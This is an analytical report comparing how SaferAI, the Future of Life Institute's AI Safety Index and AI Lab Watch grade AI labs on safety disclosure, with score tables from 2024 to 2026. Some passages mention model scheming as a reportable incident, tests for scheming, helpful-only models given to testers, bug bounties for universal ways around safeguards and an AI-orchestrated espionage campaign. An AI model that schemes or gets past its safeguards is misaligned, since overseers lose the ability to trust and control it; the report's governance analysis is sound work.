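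Microsoft has the highest score for describing its governance, because it explains how the framework fits into its existing corporate oversight and promises a review every six months. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on informing peers and governments because they specify what they would share and with whom. OpenAI mentions working with government and industry but doesn't say what it would tell them.

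Leaving aside risk models, the five disclosure criteria make up only 2.5% of the total score. None of the 65 criteria rewards publishing safety research. The scores on individual criteria are therefore a better guide to a lab's openness than the overall ranking. On these five criteria together, Anthropic scores 74%, Microsoft 61%, OpenAI 59%, Google DeepMind and xAI 29% each, and Meta 27%. Microsoft comes second despite scoring only 18% overall.

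These figures come from the full score table, which does not always match the paper's text. For instance, Stelling and colleagues write that Google DeepMind scored 50% for informing peers and governments, but the table shows 10%. The higher figure would raise Google DeepMind's result on the five criteria from 29% to 35%, but would add less than 0.2 points to its total.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

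SaferAI graded the first round, in October 2024, out of five. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains that "strong" risk management required a grade above four, and every company was far below that. Meta's result was equivalent to 14% and xAI's to 0%, according to TIME, and Google DeepMind came second, ahead of OpenAI.

In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. None rated better than "weak". The March 2026 version of the paper by Stelling and colleagues gives these scores for all twelve labs:

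| Lab | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
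| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. A lab that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 51%, which means much of the shortfall comes from labs not adopting promises that competitors have already made in writing. SaferAI also sets a deliberately ambitious standard by comparing a young industry with ones that have had decades to develop their practices, and it says low scores may be natural at this stage.

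SaferAI scores only labs that have published a safety framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, promised one at a summit in Seoul in 2024 but had not published it when SaferAI did its assessment, so they have no score. Cohere, which published the framework it promised, is at the bottom of the table.

The five labs' totals changed by no more than two points between July 2025 and the March 2026 paper, but some component scores changed far more. xAI's score for risk identification rose from 5% in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a July 2025 table based on SaferAI's criteria, to 22% in the paper. Its score for putting at least partly numerical limits on the risk it would accept fell from 75% in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) to zero in the paper.

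xAI had replaced its framework in August 2025, but the criterion had changed too. The July version asked for such limits on "most" risks and the later one on "all". xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for losing control of an AI system, so the stricter wording may explain much of the drop. Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their method fixed so that readers can follow changes over time. On this criterion, at least, the wording did not stay fixed.

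### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. Changes to the method account for some of this. SaferAI considered all public documents in the first round, including system cards and research papers, but only safety frameworks in the second. This change would especially hurt a lab that published more than it promised. The SaferAI team also told TIME that the method had become more detailed, which explained part of the difference in scores.

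Anthropic had also weakened its commitments. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy was still in force when SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Version 2.0 replaced it on 15 October, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version SaferAI later scored had a less detailed procedure for responding to danger than the original and no longer mentioned planning for a pause. In May 2025, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic also removed a commitment to protect models of that class against insider threats, such as an employee working for a foreign state. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called this "very bad process".

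Stelling and colleagues describe similar changes at Google DeepMind. Since its original framework, the lab had made some safeguards depend on the rest of the industry adopting them, dropped a target date for implementation and replaced a fixed testing schedule with "regular" tests. Campos told TIME that Google scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. He also called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure".

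However, that failure to publish could not directly lower the score, because SaferAI had stopped grading publication and scored only the framework. Campos's complaint about solid commitments explains the score better. Neither he nor Stelling and colleagues say how many points came from the new method and how many from weaker promises. Finding out would require scoring the 2024 frameworks against the 2025 criteria.

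### Promises compared with publication

SaferAI grades commitments, giving up breadth for rigour. A framework is a formal promise about what a lab will keep doing, whereas a system card or research paper may describe something it did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody specified in advance. Its framework does not mention the practice, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic still did it. They also note that larger labs publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage, and that system cards from the same lab vary in depth.

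This approach makes changes easy to see. xAI promised in its February 2025 framework to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but wrote in the August version only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that oversaw risk decisions, and the September 2025 revision replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Anyone can check SaferAI's judgement by comparing the two texts, whereas a judgement about a lab's unwritten habits would be much harder to check.

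California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large lab violates its own framework. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, while SaferAI gives precise ones higher scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a lab to liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to make labs accountable.

The weakness of scoring promises is that labs may disclose less or more than they promise. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. It still has 75% for reporting its risks, three times Google DeepMind's score. Google DeepMind has the second-highest publication count in the Future of Life Institute's list, but none of those papers can raise its SaferAI score. OpenAI has 10% for informing peers and governments, yet it told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses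 its researchers found while testing unreleased models.

Even a promise that a lab keeps may do little for safety. SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A lab could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything, or hire auditors who lack expertise or independence, and still score well. Labs with less capable models can make ambitious promises more easily, because they may not have to act on them soon. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a lab other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading labs could learn from these companies, but acknowledge that the companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

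G42's third place calls for particular caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning, so readers can check whether the framework deserves its marks. But a high score from an organisation that helped draft the document is weaker evidence than one from an outsider, because the drafters know what the criteria reward.

Small differences in the ranking also depend on judgement. The assessors admit that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. If they had given OpenAI 50% instead of 25% for publishing risk models, its total would have risen by one point, to roughly the same as Anthropic's. Many such changes would still leave a large gap between those two labs and most of the others.

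The total score depends little on actual disclosure, as Anthropic's newest framework shows. The March 2026 scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026 without the earlier commitment to pause unilaterally. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for the update is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, not just one. SaferAI's team notes that Anthropic, unlike some other labs, explained its reasons at length.

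The new policy also introduces regular risk reports, with rules on publication, redactions and external review. In the first report, Anthropic went beyond the analysis in its system cards and wrote that it expected to publish one every three to six months. Under SaferAI's weights, losing all credit for the pause commitment would lower Anthropic's score by about 1.6 points. A perfect score for sharing test results would add only 0.1 points, because Anthropic already had 90% for promising to share them. Anthropic could gain up to three points for publishing risk models, but only if the new policy committed it to publishing them in full.

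## The AI Safety Index: an expert panel, public documents and a company questionnaire

SaferAI's assessors read only what labs have promised in writing. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also considers which tests labs run, how their models perform on safety benchmarks, how the companies govern themselves and treat whistleblowers, and what their leaders say in public. FLI's staff gather the evidence, and outside experts use it to assign US-style letter grades. In a two-page summary of the July 2026 edition, FLI says it aims to create reputational pressure on labs to meet higher standards.

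### From evidence to letter grades

The July 2026 edition covers nine labs. FLI chose them mainly by their rank on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026. It also considered how much each company was investing and wanted at least one lab from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition.

The Index has 37 indicators in six domains: six in Risk Assessment, nine in Current Harms, four each in Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability, and ten in Information Sharing. An indicator is usually just a heading for FLI's findings on each lab, and FLI grades only the domain as a whole, whereas AI Lab Watch and SaferAI give points for every criterion.

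FLI's staff emailed the labs a questionnaire on 20 April and collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews, testimony and news reports. They sorted everything into one grading sheet per domain, which defines each indicator and explains why it matters. The sheets also summarise relevant laws in the European Union, three American states and China. FLI included the Chinese rules because companies there deal with safety more through regulators than through public pledges, and reviewers used to American practice might misread how little those companies say publicly.

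On 3 June, FLI sent the sheets to seven volunteer reviewers. Five are university researchers who work on AI or its risks: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI says it picked people without conflicts of interest. The panel grades labs partly on their attitude to regulation, so Revanur's work is relevant, though it doesn't give her a stake in any lab.

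Reviewers gave every lab a letter grade in each domain they assessed, though not all of them assessed all six. FLI defined each letter against an absolute standard rather than the other labs' performance, but it set no weights within a domain. One reviewer could therefore grade Information Sharing mostly on incident reports and another mostly on lobbying.

FLI then averaged the reviewers' grades to get a lab's score in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, one governance indicator would make up about 4.2% of a lab's overall score, and one information-sharing indicator about 1.7%.

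FLI publishes the averages and some anonymous remarks, but keeps individual grades confidential and does not say how many reviewers graded each domain. Readers therefore can't see how much the panel disagreed. An average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D.

### What the questionnaire adds

The questionnaire asks for information that labs often leave out of their public documents. FLI gives the number of questions as 35 in its description of the method and 34 in the questionnaire's introduction. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover external testing, internal use of models, safety teams and emergency plans. Most are multiple choice. Labs can skip any question, and FLI asks them not to include confidential information because it publishes the answers in full. Five of the nine labs replied.

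For this edition, FLI revised its questionnaire to ask whether each external evaluator has financial or governance ties to the company or a material commercial dependence on it. OpenAI listed the government institutes US CAISI and UK AISI and the nonprofit METR as testers with no financial ties. It did not list Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, although all three tested GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI gives outside testers free model credits and offers to pay them, though some decline payment. Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results, but a tester who hopes for more work from a lab still has a reason to judge it leniently.

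The answers also show what access testers had to the models. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The greatest access Google DeepMind gave to Gemini 3.1 Pro was a version with its safety filters switched off. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks.

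The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked companies whether outside testers had finished testing a model before or after the company began using it widely. Meta answered "before". OpenAI answered "after", and the reviewers criticized it for this. FLI's findings call OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing, although Meta's answer appears in the same report. Anthropic and Google DeepMind left the question blank and avoided that criticism, so a lab can do better by not answering than by giving an unflattering answer.

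Another question is whether a lab has a written policy of telling the authorities when tests show that a model is too dangerous to release, even if the lab keeps the model in-house. OpenAI said it has no such policy, while Z.ai said its policy requires it to tell a regulator. Google DeepMind quoted the line in its safety framework that says it aims to share relevant information with governments. Anthropic and Meta did not answer. This is one of the survey's most direct questions about withheld risk findings, because the public might never hear of a model that a lab decided not to release.

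Google DeepMind's answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro shows both the value of the survey and how FLI can misread it. FLI asked whether the released model was the same one that had gone through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the option for labs that had changed the model afterwards and documented every change. In the text box, however, it wrote that there had been "very minor fine-tuning changes" and that the model card for 3.1 Pro did not mention them. It pointed to a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. The grading sheet contains only the ticked option, so a reviewer who relied on it would have thought the changes were documented. The published survey prints the same answer, with its reference to Gemini, in OpenAI's column.

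### The ten information-sharing indicators

Seven of the ten indicators have answers that fit in a table. The last column gives the panel's grade for the whole domain.

| Lab | System prompts | Behaviour specification | G7 report | EU code | Seoul commitments | FLI survey | Superintelligence Statement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Published | Submitted | Signed | Signed | Answered | 6 staff | B+ |
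| OpenAI | No | Published | Submitted | Signed | Signed | Answered | 4 staff | B- |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Submitted | Signed | Signed | Answered | 5 staff | B- |
| Meta | No | No | No | Declined | Signed | Answered | None | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | No stance | Signed | Answered | Chief executive | D |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No stance | Not signed | No answer | None | D |
| xAI | Published | No | No | One chapter | Signed | No answer | None | D |
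| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No stance | Not signed | No answer | None | D- |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Signed | Signed | No answer | None | D- |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a lab gives its model before the user types anything. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024. It logs changes to them but leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI began publishing its prompts after two unauthorised changes to them in 2025, one of which led its model, Grok, to make racially charged statements. FLI found that xAI had last updated the published prompts in December 2025.

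A behaviour specification sets out how a lab wants its models to act. Anthropic has its constitution, and OpenAI has its Model Spec, a rulebook of about 28,000 words that it had revised five times by the end of 2025. Meta has promised to publish one. These documents help outsiders spot when a model isn't acting as its maker intended, but they don't include the results of the lab's tests for dangerous abilities.

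Three more indicators record participation in voluntary schemes. The G7's Hiroshima Process has a questionnaire on safety practices, including risk assessment and incident management, and the OECD publishes the replies in full. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish a safety framework, which Z.ai and Mistral have still not done. Only the G7 scheme requires companies to disclose anything to take part. In this part of the sheet, FLI also mistakenly lists Google DeepMind's framework as still being implemented, although the company had said in the survey that it was fully implemented.

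Serious incident reporting is the indicator closest to risk findings. FLI checks whether companies have committed to reporting serious incidents and whether they have a record of doing so. These incidents include large-scale misuse, near misses, scheming by a model and the discovery of abilities that threaten national security. Anthropic has a document on how its staff identify an incident, assemble a response team and notify the authorities. It also publishes reports on misuse, including one in November 2025 about what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. FLI lists nine OpenAI reports since February 2024 on malicious uses that the company disrupted, although two of the entries link to the same page. It lists one such report from Google DeepMind.

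FLI found less from the other labs. Meta has committed to updating a model's safety report after a major incident. FLI found nothing from xAI about notifying governments and nothing at all from Mistral. For the three Chinese labs, it cites rules that require companies to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, but these rules are weak evidence of what each company does.

Most of the reports on this list are about people misusing models. A lab can regularly report on hackers it has banned without saying much about what its models do on their own. FLI also notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information on threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026, the Forum reported that its members had shared such information, but it didn't say which members or what they had shared. This gives graders a rare chance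 to credit confidential reporting, but they would have to rely on the Forum's statement.

FLI's indicator on extreme risks covers how often and how specifically a company and its leaders talk about AI causing a catastrophe. It leaves out research papers, system cards and safety frameworks, which FLI covers elsewhere, so it does not show whether a company publishes its test results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called such warnings "distraction tactics". Elon Musk has warned for over a decade that AI could destroy humanity, but FLI finds that his company xAI does not share information on extreme risks.

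The last indicator covers lobbying and public positions on AI safety laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill, but its co-founder Greg Brockman helped start Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it considers burdensome rules. Google and Meta belong to a trade association that opposed the Illinois bill.

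Reviewers did not always stick to the evidence in the sheet. FLI lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, but according to its summary of the panel's views, reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill. They may have been thinking of a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align the state's rules with federal and international ones. FLI describes the letter a few lines further down without linking it to the bill.

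These two indicators affect what the grade means. Under FLI's scale, a lab earns an A in Information Sharing if it gives detailed, verifiable disclosures, cooperates fully with external evaluators and advocates stronger safety standards. A company that published every test result but lobbied against regulation would not meet that standard. A lab gets an F if it "withholds or distorts safety information", among other failings. No lab received an F, but reviewers can only mark a lab down for withholding information if they know about it.

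The table also shows that the grade depends little on how many of the listed measures a company has taken. Alibaba and DeepSeek have the same entries in all seven columns, but Alibaba got a D and DeepSeek a D-. Mistral signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments, but it also got a D-, the lowest grade, while DeepSeek signed neither. FLI's summary describes Mistral as the most dismissive of all the companies about extreme risks, which may explain its grade. xAI publishes its system prompts but got the same D as Alibaba.

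### Credit for answering FLI and for supporting its statement

Two of the ten indicators concern a lab's dealings with FLI itself. One records whether the lab answered the survey. Answering is a reasonable sign of openness, because the answers are public and some contain facts that would otherwise have been hard to find. But the indicator is crude, because a lab gets the same entry whether it answers every question or skips the awkward ones. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both skipped the whistleblowing section. A lab that published the same facts on its own website but ignored the survey would have no entry. Replying can also help a lab twice, once under this indicator and again when FLI uses the answers as evidence in other domains.

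The other indicator is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. FLI's definition of the indicator describes a letter with a broad coalition of supporters. Neither the definition nor the domain's table of contents mentions FLI's own part in the letter, but FLI's entry on Z.ai's public statements calls it "the FLI's superintelligence statement".

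Signing this letter expresses a political position and discloses nothing about a lab's models. A lab that publishes everything it knows about its models could still oppose a ban. It is also awkward for FLI to grade companies on whether they support its own campaign, especially when the definition given to reviewers omits that the campaign is FLI's. The effect on the grades was probably small. Z.ai's Peng Zhang is the only one of the nine chief executives to have signed, and Z.ai still got a D. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades, although none of their leaders signed.

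Of the ten indicators, only incident reporting is mainly about risk findings, though the G7 questionnaire touches on them. None of the ten is about safety research.

### Disclosure in the other domains

Much of the evidence on what labs publish about research and testing is in other parts of the Index. The publication count, taken from AI Lab Watch, is in the Existential Safety domain, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. According to FLI, these three labs scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The panel found that none of them had an explicit strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. Publishing papers can therefore raise a lab's grade in this domain, but not by much. Google DeepMind got a lower grade than OpenAI despite having published more papers (40 to 28), so the number of papers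 does not decide the grade.

For Risk Assessment, reviewers saw a summary of what each lab reported about its tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported on all five. OpenAI reported nothing on manipulation, and xAI reported nothing on automated AI research. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported on none of the five. Z.ai had published a cybersecurity score, but as a measure of ability, not part of a risk assessment.

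A separate indicator covers how clearly labs explain their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described the tools they gave their models, how many attempts the models got on some tasks and whether they tested versions that do not refuse. Much of the detail for Gemini 3.1 Pro came from Google DeepMind's report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. xAI mentioned only that it had tested versions without safeguards, and the remaining four labs explained nothing. Here FLI checks whether a lab describes its methods, and a lab could clearly describe a weak method. Stein-Perlman complained on AI Safety Claims that the methods were often too weak.

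FLI also asks whether external evaluators can publish what they find. No lab chose the survey's most generous option, an advance commitment to reproduce an independent report in the model card without redactions. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests on a released model, but they need its approval to publish anything from before the release. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards. It pointed out that METR published a report after such a review and wrote that OpenAI's changes did not affect the report's conclusions. Some findings by government testers stay private because the testers prefer it.

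Anthropic lets evaluators publish their reports after a review in which it may redact parts. Google DeepMind writes its own high-level summary of the findings and decides what to include, and Meta did not specify its terms. These answers fit SaferAI's finding that no lab promises to let evaluators write their reports independently, but the labs' practices vary more than their scores of zero suggest.

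Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding ways around a model's safeguards, have a similar problem. FLI treats them as a sign of openness. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal method, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5.5's protections against biological misuse. Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public may not learn about the weaknesses they find. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects advance notice.

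Whistleblowers can sometimes reveal what a lab has held back. FLI's own staff, with help from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, scored each lab's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. One item measures whether the policy protects employees who report that the company has deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, suppressed safety test results or failed to disclose risks adequately. On this item, Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10, OpenAI scored 2 and the other five labs scored 0.

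OpenAI's score of 2 out of 10 on this item is consistent with its survey answers. It said that its policy covers pressure to suppress safety concerns, but did not tick the option for misleading communications to outsiders about what its models can do. OpenAI publishes its policy, so anyone can read the wording and dispute the score. Google and Meta both scored 10, but their policies are not public. Google's score rests on what the company has told FLI.

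Another item covers employees who go to the media after internal channels and regulators have failed them, or when the public is in imminent danger. Google scored 10 and OpenAI 5, while Anthropic, Meta and the rest scored zero. Across all items, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The panel had these scores as evidence when grading Governance and Accountability, and reviewers could weigh them as they liked.

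### The July 2026 grades

The panel's averages produced these grades:

| Lab | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 |
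| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 |

An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the edition lists only the whole-letter values, which would not be enough to produce a C+ or a D-.

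FLI evidently rounds down to a letter grade, both overall and in each domain. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 gets a C+ (2.3), although it is closer to a B- (2.7). The six letters in Anthropic's row average 2.55, so some of its domain scores must have been higher than the printed letters. Mistral's row would average 0.12 if every F stood for zero, but its overall score is 0.33, so some reviewers must have given it better than an F in a domain where it failed overall.

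FLI's results give OpenAI a C+ in the text but a C in the table, and Axios also reported a C. The C is right because FLI rounds down, and OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given OpenAI a C+, but it would also have raised Anthropic to a B-.

OpenAI's grade fell from the C+ it received in December 2025, but its score only slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. A drop of 0.03 in the overall average equals a drop of 0.18 in one domain. If five reviewers graded that domain, three of them could cause the drop by each marking OpenAI one step (0.3 points) lower, for example B- instead of B. Since December, FLI had also added Trager to the panel and added two indicators to Current Harms, on major safety incidents and military use. A change this small could come from any of these and is not evidence that OpenAI became less safe or less open.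 The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is even smaller, at 0.01, and does not show a meaningful difference between them.

Some differences are too large to dismiss in this way. Google DeepMind is 0.69 points ahead of Meta, and a single domain could produce that gap only if their grades in it differed by more than four points. The leading three companies also have by far the highest grades in Information Sharing.

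Those three companies get their best grades in Information Sharing, which raises their overall scores a little. Without it, Anthropic would score about 2.5, OpenAI about 2.2 and Google DeepMind about 1.8, which would lower Google DeepMind's grade from C to C-. These figures are estimates because each letter grade covers a range of averages, such as 2.7 to just under 3.0 for a B-.

The text has some smaller slips. FLI writes that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, although the highest grade in the table is a D+. It also says OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, where three labs have the same C+. OpenAI may still lead, since the scores behind those letters could differ, but FLI does not print them.

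### What FLI has to take on trust

FLI acknowledges that the reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. The method may also undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture. The most serious limitation is that FLI has to take labs' official reports as true.

Reviewers can sometimes use other evidence to correct a lab's account. Meta scored well on parts of its whistleblowing policy, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a memoir about the company. She faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. The panel learned of the enforcement from news coverage of an arbitration ruling.

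Test results rarely get that kind of check. One Risk Assessment indicator covers whether a lab has hired independent experts to verify its dangerous-capability evaluations and its interpretation of the results. FLI entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine labs. If a lab ran a test badly, or left an alarming result out of its system card, the reviewers would probably have graded it on what it published.

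Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 is set to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor will see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. That would give FLI's reviewers better evidence than a lab's own claims, though the audit will cover whether a developer followed its safety framework, not whether the framework required the right tests.

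## Where the scorecards agree and disagree

In July 2025 all three scorecards ranked Anthropic first, but they ranked the other labs differently, partly because they grade different things. The table compares their designs and gives an estimate of how much of each total score depends on a lab disclosing its safety research or risk findings.

| | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
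| What it grades | Actions against extreme risks | Commitments in safety frameworks | Practices, policies, model performance and public positions |
| Evidence | Public information | Safety frameworks only | Public documents, news reports, benchmarks and a company survey |
| Who grades | One researcher | Four SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts, using evidence gathered by FLI's staff |
| Scale | 0–100% | 0–100%, in seven steps | A+ to F, averaged as 4.3 to 0 |
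| Weights | Set for every category and criterion | Set for all 65 criteria | Equal for the six domains, none set within a domain |
| Share for publishing research | Up to 14% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Share for disclosing risk findings | Up to 8% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| **Both together** | **Up to 22%** | **6.5%** | **10.3%** |

### How much openness counts

The shares cover only items that reward disclosure itself. The 22% for AI Lab Watch is an upper limit because it includes points for boosting safety research, and labs earn some of those points by mentoring outside researchers and giving them access to models.

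Most of SaferAI's 6.5% comes from published risk models, which describe how harm could occur rather than what a lab found when testing its own system. Without them, the share would be 2.5%.

The figures for the Index assume that reviewers weight every indicator in a domain equally. The publication count is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so its share is 4.2%. The 6.1% for risk findings covers three indicators: incident reporting (1.7%), the G7 questionnaire (1.7%) and how openly labs describe their elicitation (2.8%). AI Lab Watch also includes support for outside researchers. FLI has a separate indicator for this, and adding it would raise the Index's share to 14.4%.

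On these assumptions, a lab that went from an F to an A for its research publications would gain 0.17 points overall, about half the distance from a C to a C+. The effect could be larger or smaller because reviewers choose their own weights. Published papers could count for as much as a sixth of the overall grade if a reviewer judged Existential Safety entirely by them, or for nothing if the reviewer ignored them.

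Openness also counts indirectly, because labs seldom get credit for tests they keep secret. This affects AI Lab Watch's risk assessment category, weighted at 27%, and most of the Index's Risk Assessment domain. It doesn't affect SaferAI's scores, because its assessors disregard test results.

### The rankings in July 2025

The three projects published or updated their scores within a few days of each other in July 2025, so the scores can be compared fairly. Five labs appear in all three sets. The Index scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

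| Lab | AI Lab Watch, 13 July | SaferAI, 17 July | AI Safety Index, 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (27%) | 1st (35%) | 1st (2.64) |
| OpenAI | 3rd (17%) | 2nd (33%) | 2nd (2.10) |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd (21%) | 4th (20%) | 3rd (1.76) |
| Meta | 4th (5%) | 3rd (22%) | 5th (1.06) |
| xAI | 5th (3%) | 5th (18%) | 4th (1.23) |

The scorecards agree on which lab is better in seven of the ten possible pairs among the five labs. They all rank Anthropic above the other four, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. Only AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI, only SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind, and only the Index ranks xAI above Meta.

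The scorecards rank the five labs in fairly similar orders. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.8 between AI Lab Watch and the Index and 0.7 for each of the other two pairings. But five labs are too few to prove much, since two random orderings would reach 0.7 or more about one time in nine.

The Future of Life Institute's Index has since moved closer to the other two scorecards on one of the disputed pairs, xAI and Meta. xAI's lead shrank to 1.17 against 1.10 in the December 2025 edition, and by July 2026 Meta led by 1.32 to 0.65.

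### Why Google DeepMind's place varies

Google DeepMind came second, third or fourth depending on the scorecard, and Meta's place varied just as much. Google DeepMind's rank may vary because it publishes a lot of safety research but commits to little. Stelling and colleagues, whose scorecard is the only one to rank it below Meta, explain the difference similarly. They say Google DeepMind's framework relies on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", while Meta commits more explicitly to risk modelling and to monitoring models after release. They add that the other scorecards take research output and system cards into account.

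In AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind leads OpenAI by 3.6 points, 2.7 of which come from the category for boosting safety research. Without that category, and with the weights of the others scaled up to total 100%, Google DeepMind scores 15% and OpenAI 14%. The remaining lead comes from Google DeepMind's higher scores for planning, scheming and security, which slightly outweigh OpenAI's advantage in risk assessment and risk information.

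In the March 2026 version of SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind is 13 points behind OpenAI. Six of those points come from risk governance, where Google DeepMind scores 11% and OpenAI scores 35%. Google DeepMind also trails on the other three groups of criteria, but by smaller margins.

Research explains less of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in AI Lab Watch. It accounts for only 3.9 of the 16.4 points, while risk assessment accounts for 7.6. Without the research category, Google DeepMind would still score about 15% and Meta 1%. Stein-Perlman ranks Google DeepMind far above Meta mainly because Google DeepMind does more to test its models for dangerous abilities.

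Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind overall in SaferAI's ranking, largely because its framework includes a handful of threat scenarios. These count towards risk modelling, which is worth a tenth of the total. Meta scores 41% there and Google DeepMind 13%, which gives Meta a 2.8-point advantage in the total, without which it would rank below Google DeepMind. Meta's promises aren't firmer in every area, since Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, 27% to 20%.

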